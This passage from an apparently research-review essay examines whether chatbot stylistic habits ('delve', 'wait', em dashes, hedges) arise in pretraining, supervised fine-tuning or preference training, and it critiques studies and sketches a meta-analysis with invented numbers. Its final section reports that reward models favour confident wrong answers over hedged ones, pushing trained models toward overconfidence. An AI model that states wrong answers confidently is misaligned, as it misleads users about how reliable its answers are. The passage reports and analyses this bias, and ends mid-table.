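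The Llama 3.1 pair is the only one in which the base model scores higher, and this result depends on "delve into". The base model used the phrase at 178 times the baseline rate, and its ratios for all features add up to 297. The instruct model's highest ratio for any feature was 87, so without "delve into" its mean would be at least 1.4 times the base model's. The baseline rate for the phrase is also uncertain, since the published figure corresponds to about 18 occurrences in 30 million tokens.

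Even a convincing null result would have been mainly about layout. When Mahapatra scored the models on headers and the two kinds of list alone, these accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the models' overall scores, compared with 0.1% for the tonal words.

The Mistral pair is also mismatched, because it compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruct model, which was not made from that base. Mahapatra treats only the Llama pairs as having gone through RLHF, but *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes OLMo 2's later training as SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, so the OLMo pair probably includes preference training as well. None of the four pairs separates the effect of SFT from that of any training that followed. The study is also a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its zero counts for some common phrases raise doubts about the matching.

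One of Mahapatra's results does favour the pretraining version. Llama 3.2, Mistral and the other recent base models, which had no assistant training, used the features at about 3 to 12 times the baseline on average. Context shift would produce this pattern, but so would chatbot answers in the pretraining text.

### Habits learned from example answers

The SFT version has better evidence, because some developers publish their example answers and checkpoints from different training stages. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used Tülu 3 to trace odd habits back to the training data. Developers assemble this data from many datasets, each meant to teach one thing, but the model also learns each dataset's accidental regularities.

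Tülu 3, for example, tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The researchers found this pattern in more than 100,000 of the roughly 940,000 SFT examples. Among problems with parts numbered 1 and 2, 93% of the answers contained the phrase. A model trained on data with the phrase removed never wrote it, and a model trained on data diluted with similar problems that lacked the phrase wrote it less often. This causal test rules out pretraining and preference training as sources of this phrase.

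Murray and colleagues also checked whether such habits survive the later stages. They measured three habits in the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, comparing prompts with and without the feature that triggers each habit. The habits included answering very briefly in Malay and Indonesian, and leaving out introductions such as "Sure, here is the code" when the prompt contained "Write a Python function". All three persisted, though the later stages strengthened some and weakened others, with no pattern that the researchers could predict.

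This supports the SFT view by suggesting that preference training doesn't replace the model's existing style. But the researchers picked habits they had already found in the SFT data, so the study can show that those habits persist and would miss any that DPO introduced. Strengthening or weakening a habit is also a change in wording.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid that selection in a broader study, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, which compared answers on 25 measures, from grammar to the way answers open and close. In two training pipelines, the conventions that distinguish one model from another emerged during SFT, and preference training then reshaped some of them.

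Their comparison of 18 finished models also helps to separate the SFT version from context shift. For each measure they calculated

(D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same question, D_inter is the distance between answers from different models to the same question, and D_random is the distance between randomly chosen answers. A score of 1 means that two models differ no more from each other than one model differs from itself. A score of 0 means that their answers are as far apart as random ones.

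The models used function words such as "the" and "of" in similar ways, with a score of 0.70. The scores were lower for headers (0.24), openings (0.12) and closings (0.10). If assistants simply reproduced the explanatory part of the web, we would expect their openings and closings to be similar too, since their pretraining texts probably overlap a good deal. Context shift may well explain the shared grammar, but the openings and closings, which include much of the relational wording, look more like the product of each developer's later training.

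Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found that preference training can add to SFT's effect on style. They studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which Chinese commentators consider typical of chatbots. Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate in a human reference, but the humans were answering different prompts, so some of the gap could be context shift. In open models, both SFT and preference training tended to make the construction more frequent.

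The same researchers tested five reward models on pairs of texts that differed only in whether the sentence read "not X, but Y" or "Y, not X". When a separate judge had given both versions equal quality scores, three of the reward models scored "not X, but Y" higher in 73% to 78% of the pairs that weren't ties. Another, InternLM2, scored the reverse order higher when the answer didn't need the contrast. Preference training could therefore plausibly make "not X, but Y" more common, at least for developers who use one of the first three models.

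The effect of each training stage on the breadth of a model's output also varies. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how far each stage of OLMo 2's training narrowed the range of continuations in story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT narrowed it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. These figures don't measure wording, but they show that a claim about which stage matters most may not hold even across two sizes of the same model family.

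### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete history of a single word, "wait", which reasoning models often write before they recheck a step. Many people credit reinforcement learning with this habit. The paper counts the word in models' answers to mathematics problems at successive points in training. The rates below are per 1,000 tokens.

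| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining of Olmo 3 7B | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| Long-document training of Olmo 3 7B | 4.03 | 4.94 |
| Reinforcement learning directly on the Olmo 3 7B base model | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| Reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 7B Think, after SFT and DPO | 3.86 | 4.52 |
| Reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model that had learned "wait" from 512 examples | 7.52 | 0 |

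Olmo 3 acquired the word during midtraining, when its developers added worked reasoning to the data. Models whose base lacks the word usually acquire it from SFT on such reasoning, as 13 of 14 did in this study. Reinforcement learning alone almost never produced it. In 17 of 18 runs that started from a base model without the word, its frequency stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18.

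The reward formula predicts this, since it leaves a probability of zero at zero. The one exception among the 18 runs is also consistent with the formula, because its base model did write "wait", once in 434,190 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, an increase of more than a hundredfold if that single occurrence reflects the base model's usual rate.

So the study supports the claim that models inherit their wording, but the table also shows that reinforcement learning can change that wording substantially. It more than doubled the word's rate in one model and eliminated the word in another. A control run with a higher length limit showed that the elimination wasn't a side effect of shorter answers. The effect also depended on the training recipe. When Kou and colleagues applied their own version of reinforcement learning to the Olmo 3 base model, the word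 became slightly less frequent.

This evidence applies to preference training only by analogy. The rewards came from checking mathematical answers, so a model gained nothing directly by writing "wait", whereas a reward model can directly reward a phrase. The study offers only a hint about DPO, the preference stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. The rate was 4.8 at the end of an SFT series from the Olmo 3 base model and 3.9 when reinforcement learning began in the Think model. That would be a fall of about a fifth, but the researchers compare rates only within a single series, because sampling settings can change them greatly.

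Reinforcement learning can produce unfamiliar language under other conditions. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that if only the final answer earns a reward, nothing limits how far the wording of the reasoning can drift from human language. SFT does limit this drift, because the model learns to match a fixed set of examples. In the paper's experiments, drift arose on new tasks that the model couldn't solve with what it had already learned. The proof covers the reasoning, not the answers readers see, but it shows that the results for "wait" don't necessarily hold for every word.

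### Stylistic tokens and prompted base models

An older argument for this view comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023). The paper took answers written by chat models and checked which token the base model ranked most likely at each position, given the same preceding text. At most positions, this matched the chat model's token. Where the two differed, the tokens were mostly stylistic, such as discourse markers and safety disclaimers. Many readers took this as support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

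The result is evidence against the view that the style is mostly there before preference training, since it suggests that the content is there before later training and that the style changes. The comparison also makes agreement more likely, because at each position the base model sees everything the chat model has written so far. After an opening such as "Here are some tips", a base model will probably continue with tips. Some of the agreement later in the answer therefore reflects a style that the chat model had already established.

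Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) offer better support for this view in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They gave base models a few example answers and rough hints about the content. The base models then wrote answers that were as similar to chat models' answers as the chat models' answers were to one another. The base models' parameters were unchanged, so they must already have been able to produce the assistant style.

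But the examples in the prompt demonstrate the style, and a base model can also imitate a legal contract if someone shows it one. This work is strong evidence that later training adds few new abilities, but it doesn't show which stage makes a model write "I'm happy to help" by default, without an example to follow.

Lake and colleagues also attribute most of the apparent loss of variety in chat models' answers to two effects of later training. It suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful text, and it produces longer answers that combine information a base model would have spread over several. Two answers can then be more alike because they contain the same information, even if their phrasing is no more uniform. The large drop in diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found at the SFT stage is therefore weak evidence that SFT also sets the style.

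### Whether recent base models are a clean baseline

Researchers who compare a base model with its instruct version assume that the base model shows how the model would write without assistant training. That assumption has become doubtful because the base model may already have been trained on chatbot answers from the web and assistant-like midtraining data.

The word "wait" shows how badly the assumption can fail. The released base model of Olmo 3 used it more than a hundred times as often as the same model had after ordinary pretraining, because the model had since been trained on reasoning text. Someone who started from the released base model would conclude that the Think model's later training had added nothing. The base model of OLMo 2 7B, from the previous generation, used "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested used it,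 at rates from 0.93 to 1.96.

The same question applies to Mahapatra's figures for "delve into". According to Murray and colleagues, the training data of Llama 3.1 ends in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Its base model could have learned the phrase from chatbot text or from people's explanatory writing.

A model trained on older text should help to decide between these explanations. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model was trained only on the Pile, which dates from 2020. On Mahapatra's prompts its mean ratio was 1.13, lower than any newer base model in the study. A model of the same design that he trained from scratch on part of the Pile wrote no headers. Context shift should affect these models as much as any others, yet they show very little amplification. However, they may be too small to treat the prompt as a request for an essay, in which case their output wouldn't be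 explanatory to begin with. A large model trained only on text from before 2022 would be a much better test.

Training on newer text doesn't always move a base model further from human style, since *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* ranks Llama 3.1's base model above the older davinci-002 overall. The size of the shift probably depends on which wording is examined and how much assistant-like text the developer added.

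If a base model was trained on chatbot answers, comparing it with its instruct version understates the effect of assistant training. The meaning of "before preference training" also becomes less clear, because the chatbots whose answers ended up on the web had usually gone through preference training themselves. The same applies to GPT-4.1, whose answers are in Olmo 3's SFT data. The DPO stage also brings in phrasing from other models. For OLMo 2, *OLMo-Detect* describes preference pairs that combine answers from 20 external models with the model's own, judged by GPT-4o.

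Checkpoints from each training stage can show when one model learned a phrase, but they can't rule out that an earlier reward model favoured it. If raters of an earlier chatbot liked "delve", a new model could learn the word from that chatbot's output during pretraining or SFT, without any preference training of its own. To test this, a developer would have to train a model on web text from before chatbots and on example answers written by people, then measure how much of the style appears before preference training.

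## The view that there is no single effect, and what pooled studies could show

A third view is that preference training has no characteristic effect on wording. On this view, it moves a model towards the wording that its raters and developer prefer and its reward model scores highly, which differs between companies and changes over time. If one assistant hedged more than its base model and another hedged less, neither result would describe the effect of RLHF in general.

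Under the reward formula, the same training can make a wording more or less common, depending only on the raters' judgements. In the earlier worked example, a 52.4% preference for a wording raised its share of answers from 10% to about 22%. If raters had chosen those answers 47.6% of the time instead, training would have cut the share from 10% to about 4%.

Few dispute that RLHF could shift wording in either direction, but there is disagreement about whether developers' raters and reward models are similar enough to shift most models the same way. Reinhart and colleagues' results suggest some similarity, since the Llama instruct models and GPT-4o overused the same grammatical constructions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* also reports that most models converge on certain features of style, although the advantage of base models over instruct models varied by language.

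### Training one model in opposite directions

The most direct test is to train copies of one model on opposite preferences. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer did this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), using questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

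Each copy moved towards the end its training favoured on all six values, even when the starting model had leaned the other way. The shift also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions. The two copies' training differed only in which answers it favoured, so that choice must have caused the difference in their behaviour.

However, Dierking and colleagues measured which position a model took, not how it phrased it. In their standard runs, every preference pair favored the same side, whereas real raters may be almost evenly split over a word. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also shifted the models' positions, so the result isn't specific to preference training.

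Reward models used in practice also differ in the language they score highly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten open reward models ranked single tokens as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed greatly, even between reward models from the same developer. One-word answers are very different from full replies, but the result makes it risky to assume that two reward models will score the same hedges or compliments highly.

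### Nigerian annotators and the Llama models

If raters pass on their own style, a change of raters should change a model's wording. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for such a change in Meta's Llama models. The annotation company Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024, between Meta's releases of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Chooi therefore treated Llama 2 as trained with the help of Nigerian annotators and Llama 3.1 as trained without it.

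The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Here, each group was a single base–instruct pair, and the models answered prompts from two public benchmarks at temperature 0.7. Chooi counted how often each pair of adjacent words occurred in the answers, in a corpus of written Nigerian English and in a corpus of US English. The distance between two texts is

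D(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M))

where P and Q are the word-pair frequencies of the two texts and M is their average. It is 0 for identical frequencies and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for texts that share no word pairs. The last column below is the distance to US English minus the distance to Nigerian English, so a higher number means that the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English.

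| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 13B, instruct | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The difference grew by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and shrank by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1, which gives a difference in differences of 0.0049. Later training moved both models away from both Nigerian and US English. Chooi describes Llama 2 as moving towards Nigerian English, but it only moved less far from the Nigerian corpus than from the US one.

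The effect is also small. Llama 3.1 moved 0.016 to 0.018 away from each corpus, more than three times the difference in differences. The comparison has only one pair of models on each side and no confidence interval, so it is hard to know whether another pair of Llama models would show the same pattern.

Chooi also looked for the word pairs behind the result, scoring each pair by multiplying how much more common it is in Nigerian than in US English by how much its change in Llama 2 exceeded its change in Llama 3.1. "It is" and "is not" scored highly among the pairs more common in Nigerian English, as did "it's a" and "it's not" among those more common in US English. Chooi links this to the formal register that many Nigerians learn at school, and argues that a general drift towards formality would have made both models avoid contractions. But the score only compares the two models' changes,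 so it would be just as high if both had dropped contractions and Llama 2 had dropped more of them.

Genre could explain these lists too. The Nigerian list includes "such as" and "by the", which are common in informational prose, while the US list includes "I was" and "and then", which are common in stories. Chooi acknowledges that the two corpora differ in subject matter and that no better-matched ones were available.

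The study doesn't settle where "delve" comes from either. Word pairs containing "delve" rose from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1, in samples of roughly 220,000 to 260,000 pairs. The rate rose eightfold in Llama 2 and sixfold in Llama 3.1, but a second occurrence in Llama 2's base sample would have cut its increase to fourfold. Llama 3.1 also ended up using the word more often than Llama 2, the opposite of what one would expect if Nigerian annotators were the word's main source.

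Chooi infers that Meta used Remotasks and calls this highly likely. Some annotation for Llama 3.1 could also have happened before March 2024, and the two models' SFT data differed. The idea for the test is good, but the study provides only weak evidence that annotators pass on their style.

### Models trained on American and British ratings

A small experiment at Stanford varied the raters more directly. It used a public dataset called PRISM. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) describes PRISM as 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 participants and 21 language models, in which participants rated each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers took about 600 preference pairs from each of several countries, all from conversations without a set topic, and used DPO to train separate copies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

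They then compared 150 texts from the US-trained copy with 140 from the UK-trained copy on 22 features of style. Only three features differed reliably, all of them slightly. The US copy used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the UK copy used more question marks. Hedging, contractions and first-person pronouns were among the features that did not differ reliably.

Even the three differences may be due to chance. With 22 independent features and 95% confidence intervals, three or more false positives would occur about one time in ten. A classifier that used all the features identified the right copy 52.7% of the time, with a spread of 9.6 points between test runs. Always answering "US" would have been right 51.7% of the time. The experiment also lacked a control in which two copies learned from different raters in the same country, so ordinary variation between training runs could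 have produced the differences.

The training signal was weak, so this doesn't show that raters have no influence. A pair qualified even if its two scores were only two points apart, and people's ratings can be much less consistent than that. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identified 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person scored an identical answer to an identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for large differences, so the number doesn't show how common they are, but many pairs with close scores could easily be in the wrong order.

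Country may also be a poor way to divide raters. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reduced the judgements of two other PRISM groups to short lists of rules. One group's rules favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured more detail, and rules from one group predicted the other's judgements poorly. The researchers used only 30 and 80 pairs of answers, and they chose these groups for their unusual preferences, so typical groups probably differ less. Still, a developer who hired mostly from the first group could plausibly get shorter answers than a developer who hired mostly from the second.

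### Em dashes

*The Last Fingerprint* makes the most explicit case that developers push the same habit, em dash use, in different directions. It traces the habit to pretraining text full of Markdown. Twelve instruct models from five companies wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 and DeepSeek V3 used 6.95, while two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

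The evidence that Meta's training suppressed dashes is that they fell from four to none between the base and instruct samples of Llama 3.1 8B. The probability of such a fall by chance alone is about 0.05. That figure is one-sided, and because the paper's theory also allows for rises, the two-sided figure of 0.10 is fairer.

But the same instruct model also wrote about 10,000 words without a dash in the main experiment. Adding those words lowers the one-sided probability to about 0.008. A real fall is therefore fairly likely if the sampling settings were similar and the four dashes didn't all come from one essay. Any fall would be from a rate already far below the human average.

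Markdown features are better evidence of suppression. Headings, bullet points, bold type and numbered lists fell from 28 in the base sample to 5 in the instruct sample. Many reward models strongly favour bold type and lists, so one might have expected a rise. These features also cluster, since a single list can contain many bullet points.

The experiment included no OpenAI base model, so there is no comparable evidence that OpenAI's training increased dash use. The paper claims an increase to 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words, but that figure is GPT-4.1's rate in a separate test with much longer essays. If GPT-4.1's base model already used ten per 1,000 words, OpenAI's later training would have changed the rate little. The paper also acknowledges that it uses "RLHF" as shorthand for many differences between companies, including their SFT data.

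Changes within one company provide some support for the view. GPT-5.4 used 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words, about a seventh of GPT-4.1's rate. *The Last Fingerprint* also cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted how often its models used dashes because of users' preferences. So a developer can raise or lower the frequency of dashes, whatever training stage it uses to do so. Nor do all language models use dashes heavily, since Mahapatra's 13 models averaged only 18.4% of the rate in pretraining text.

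### Phrases that developers remove

Developers also change wording on purpose. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, describes pipelines that remove common phrases such as "Certainly" or "as an AI model built by..." from the training data. He treats this as part of character training, which uses ordinary post-training methods to give a model a particular manner. Most of this work happens inside companies that publish little about it.

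Lambert and colleagues built an open version that combines DPO with SFT on generated text. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to be sarcastic, caring, casual or poetic, among other personalities. When asked where to buy steroids, the original model replies only that it can't help. The caring copy replies that it would "like to gently suggest" healthier approaches, and the casual copy replies that it is "not really comfortable helping with that kind of thing". All of them still refuse, so the training changed the wording much more than the decision. Other researchers have used DPO to make a model's tone less human-like, whereas many people associate preference training with warmth.

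Deliberate changes complicate the evidence for every view. If an instruct model never writes "Certainly", its raters may have disliked the word, or an engineer may have deleted it from the SFT examples. A published comparison of the base and instruct models would look the same in both cases.

### What a meta-analysis would estimate

Whether preference training shifts models' language in a general direction depends on its average effect and on how much that effect varies between models. A meta-analysis estimates both by combining results from separate studies. If there is no single effect, the average should be small compared with the variation.

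For each pair of models, a suitable effect size is the logarithm of the ratio of marker rates:

y = ln(rate after training / rate before training)

A value of 0 means no change, 0.69 means that the rate doubled, and −0.69 means that it halved. Doubling in one model and halving in another therefore average to zero. Counting markers per 100 or per 1,000 words gives the same value, since the unit cancels. To measure the effect of preference training, the two rates should come from the checkpoints immediately before and after it.

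If markers occur independently, the sampling variance of y is roughly 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of markers counted before and after training. Small counts therefore give imprecise estimates. The Llama dashes are an extreme case, because one count is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding half a dash to each count, a common correction, gives a ratio of about 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.005 (near-elimination) to 1.8 (an 80% increase).

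A random-effects model then treats each result as

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average effect across models, uᵢ is how far the true effect in pair i differs from that average, and eᵢ is sampling error. The variance of the uᵢ, written τ², is the between-model variance. Each result receives a weight of 1/(vᵢ + τ²), where vᵢ is its sampling variance. A simpler model would set τ² to zero and assume that training has the same true effect on every model, which is exactly what the no-single-effect view denies.

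The confidence interval around μ shows how precisely the study has estimated the average. Someone who wants to know what training will do to the next model needs a prediction interval, which also includes the variation between models:

μ ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when there are fewer studies. One common version uses the number of studies minus one as the degrees of freedom.

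The numbers in this example are invented. A program counts the hedges in 10,000 words from each model in three base–instruct pairs.

| Invented pair | Hedges, base | Hedges, instruct | Ratio | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 300 | 2.00 | 0.693 |
| B | 180 | 225 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| C | 225 | 180 | 0.80 | −0.223 |

The sampling variance is 0.01 for every pair (for A, 1/150 + 1/300), so all three get the same weight and μ is the plain average, 0.231, which corresponds to a 26% increase in hedging. The observed values of y have a variance of 0.21. Subtracting the 0.01 due to sampling gives τ² = 0.20, so about 95% of the variation is real variation between models. Meta-analyses report this percentage as I².

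The standard error is √(0.21/3), or 0.265, and t is 4.30. The prediction interval for y runs from −2.00 to 2.47, so the next model's hedge rate could fall to 13% of its base rate or rise to almost 12 times that rate. With only three pairs, even the confidence interval for the average runs from a ratio of 0.40 to 3.9, so the average effect could be a decrease or an increase.

Adding more pairs would narrow the confidence interval for the average much more than the prediction interval. With 30 pairs and the same average and variances, the confidence interval for the average ratio would narrow to 1.06 to 1.50, and a paper could correctly report that later training increases hedging on average. But the prediction interval would still run from 0.50 to 3.2, and later training would reduce hedging in roughly 30% of models. Supporters and opponents of a general effect could both cite this result,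 so a pooled average without τ² or a prediction interval would not settle their disagreement.

### Published meta-analyses

Searches of preprints and the wider web found no published meta-analysis of hedging, relational or first-person markers after preference training, so there is no pooled average for any of these markers and no estimate of how much the effect varies between models. Mahapatra's four pairs, recalculated earlier, are too few to provide either, and they mix many features and training stages.

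The nearest review, *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), calls the existing findings "scattered and unsynthesized". It compares AI text with human text, as do several studies that count the relevant markers. Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, found fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's essays than in those of British university students. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people advising quiz-takers used hedges about 40% more often than the models did. Pooling such results would estimate the difference between assistants and people. Preference training may not have reduced hedging at all, since the base models might already have hedged less than people.

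Researchers have pooled studies of another property of model output, its persuasiveness. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared messages written by models with messages written by people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093 and an I² of 76%. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which tested an automated system for meta-analysis, allowed any control message not written by a language model. Its average difference was 0.143, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226 and an I² of 88%.

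The first analysis suggests that models and people are about equally persuasive, while the second suggests a small advantage for models. Their different rules for including studies may explain part of the gap. In both analyses, results also varied widely between studies, so neither average is a good guide to what a new experiment would show. A meta-analysis of wording would probably face the same difficulty, since it would require choosing which models, markers and comparisons to include.

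### Obstacles to pooling

The statistical model above assumes that the pairs are independent, but language models from one family share pretraining text, example answers and often preference data. Suppose a meta-analysis included four pairs from each of three families, with a correlation of 0.8 between effects within a family. The 12 pairs would carry about as much information as 12 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) ≈ 3.5 independent pairs. A statistical model with separate variances between and within families can allow for this, but three families are too few to estimate the variance between families well.

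Different model families aren't fully independent either, because developers also train on answers from other developers' models. If a habit spread this way, a meta-analysis would count it several times, as if each developer had produced it separately.

The shortage is worse for preference training alone. The creative-writing study *Narrative Flattening* (2026) separates the stages by following one model through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but it adds only one model family. As long as most published checkpoints come from the Allen Institute, a meta-analysis could estimate the effect of that institute's preference training much better than how that effect varies between developers.

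Differences between word lists also make studies hard to pool. The hedge list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "perhaps", "likely" and forms of "seem", but not "I think" or "roughly". The study also excludes a match if a word such as "not" is among the three tokens before it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* counts "maximizers" separately from boosters, whereas the moral-judgment study puts "absolutely" and "clearly" on the same booster list. Changing the list can reverse the sign of the log ratio, which doesn't depend on the unit. If training replaced "perhaps" with "I think", the moral-judgment study's list would show a fall in hedging, while a list containing only "I think" would show a rise. Researchers could avoid this by applying one list to the original outputs from every study,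 if those outputs are available.

Prompts can change the result just as much. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, replacing a simple system prompt with a long "helpful assistant" prompt changed the style significantly in both English and Czech. The effect of a prompt can also vary widely between models. In the dash experiment, when a request for flowing prose without Markdown was added to the prompt, GPT-4.1's dash rate fell by 14% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 98%. The two models had used dashes at similar rates under the original prompt, but with the added request GPT-4.1 used them almost 50 times as often as Claude Opus 4.6. If studies used different prompts, some of the variation that a meta-analysis attributed to training would come from the prompts.

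## Does preference training make models hedge less?

Research on rewards suggests that preference training should make models hedge less, because raters and reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Yet users often complain that chat assistants hedge too much. Both could be true, since users may be tired of warnings and carefully balanced answers, while the research mostly concerns doubt about a fact, as in "I think the capital is Nouakchott".

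Assistants can hedge very little on factual questions. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Because the test looked only at finished assistants, it doesn't show whether preference training made them hedge less.

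### Hedges and boosters between training stages

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced overconfident wording to RLHF in *Relying on the Unreliable*, the usual starting point on this question. Between June and November 2023, they gave nine finished models 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The models were text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, three sizes of LLaMA 2 chat, and three versions of Claude. Each model answered every question under 49 different prompts at temperature 0.3, for 125,244 queries. The researchers read the outputs to compile lists of 76 boosters and 105 hedges, then counted them by pattern matching.

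Forty of the 49 prompts asked for wording about certainty, for instance "provide your certainty level by using a hedge or a booster". With the one prompt that asked only for an answer, markers of any kind appeared in 5% of answers according to the paper's text and 0% according to its table. Across the other 48 prompts, 20% of answers contained a booster and 14% a hedge. These figures therefore mostly describe what models write when asked to state their certainty, which users seldom do.

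Zhou and colleagues looked for the training stage at which the preference for boosters begins. They compared three GPT-3 models, which they classify as base (davinci), SFT (text-davinci-002) and RLHF (text-davinci-003). They also compared LLaMA 2's base and chat models. The base and SFT models produced more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF models produced more boosters than hedges.

Only the GPT-3 models separate SFT from RLHF, so the claim about preference training rests on one developer's models from several years ago. The balance could also have flipped from hedges to boosters without any fall in hedging, if boosters became more common. Among the finished models, the smallest LLaMA 2 chat model and Claude Instant used more hedges than boosters, and Claude 2 was close to even.

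The example answers used in SFT could also push models towards boosters. Ulmer and colleagues classified the markers in 10,000 examples from each of four SFT datasets. Boosters outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. A model trained on one of the first three could learn to sound certain before preference training starts. However, in every dataset except Aya, most of the markers were neutral or ambiguous, so classifying them differently might change whether boosters or hedges are more common. The researchers also didn't train models on these datasets to see whether their answers would show the same balance.

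### What raters and reward models penalise

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with boosters. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with boosters. So the raters disliked hedges but did not favour boosters, and they liked plain statements best.

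Even a slight dislike of hedging could have a large effect. Depending on whether the 9% is a ratio or a difference in percentage points, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.09 or 0.18 under the Bradley–Terry formula. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier worked example, preference training would reduce the share of hedged answers from 10% to about 4% or 2%. This assumes that the hedge caused the raters' choice. In real preference data, a hedged answer may also be worse because its writer knew less.

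The reward model penalised hedges much more heavily than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues made 183 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of X?", and replies built from 30 common expressions. The mean reward was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for boosters and −1.86 for hedges. If the formula relating rewards to preferences held exactly, the gap of 5.9 between plain statements and hedges would mean that the model preferred the plain statement 99.7% of the time.

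But as the researchers describe them, the replies contained only the expression, such as "I think it's", without the name of a city. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OpenAssistant reward model with complete answers. The study compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. When the answer was wrong, the model preferred the direct version in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the benchmark. That is a clear bias, but far weaker than the 2024 scores suggest.

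The newer reward models in the study were harsher. Fein and colleagues tested four of them alongside the OpenAssistant model, on questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and academic subjects. They reasoned that a sound judge should rank the four possible answers in this order, from best to worst:

correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and direct

All five reward models tended to prefer direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers, when they should have done the opposite. On average across models and benchmarks, they preferred the hedged answer only about 17% of the time. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was the Allen Institute's reward model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where it preferred the hedged answer in 62.6% of cases.

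The bias also led reward models to choose wrong answers over correct ones. Their accuracy, meaning how often they score the correct answer above a wrong one, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer contained a hedge. The paper's text gives this as "22.6%", but its results for individual models show that the drop is in percentage points.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge, in points | After the correction |
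|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
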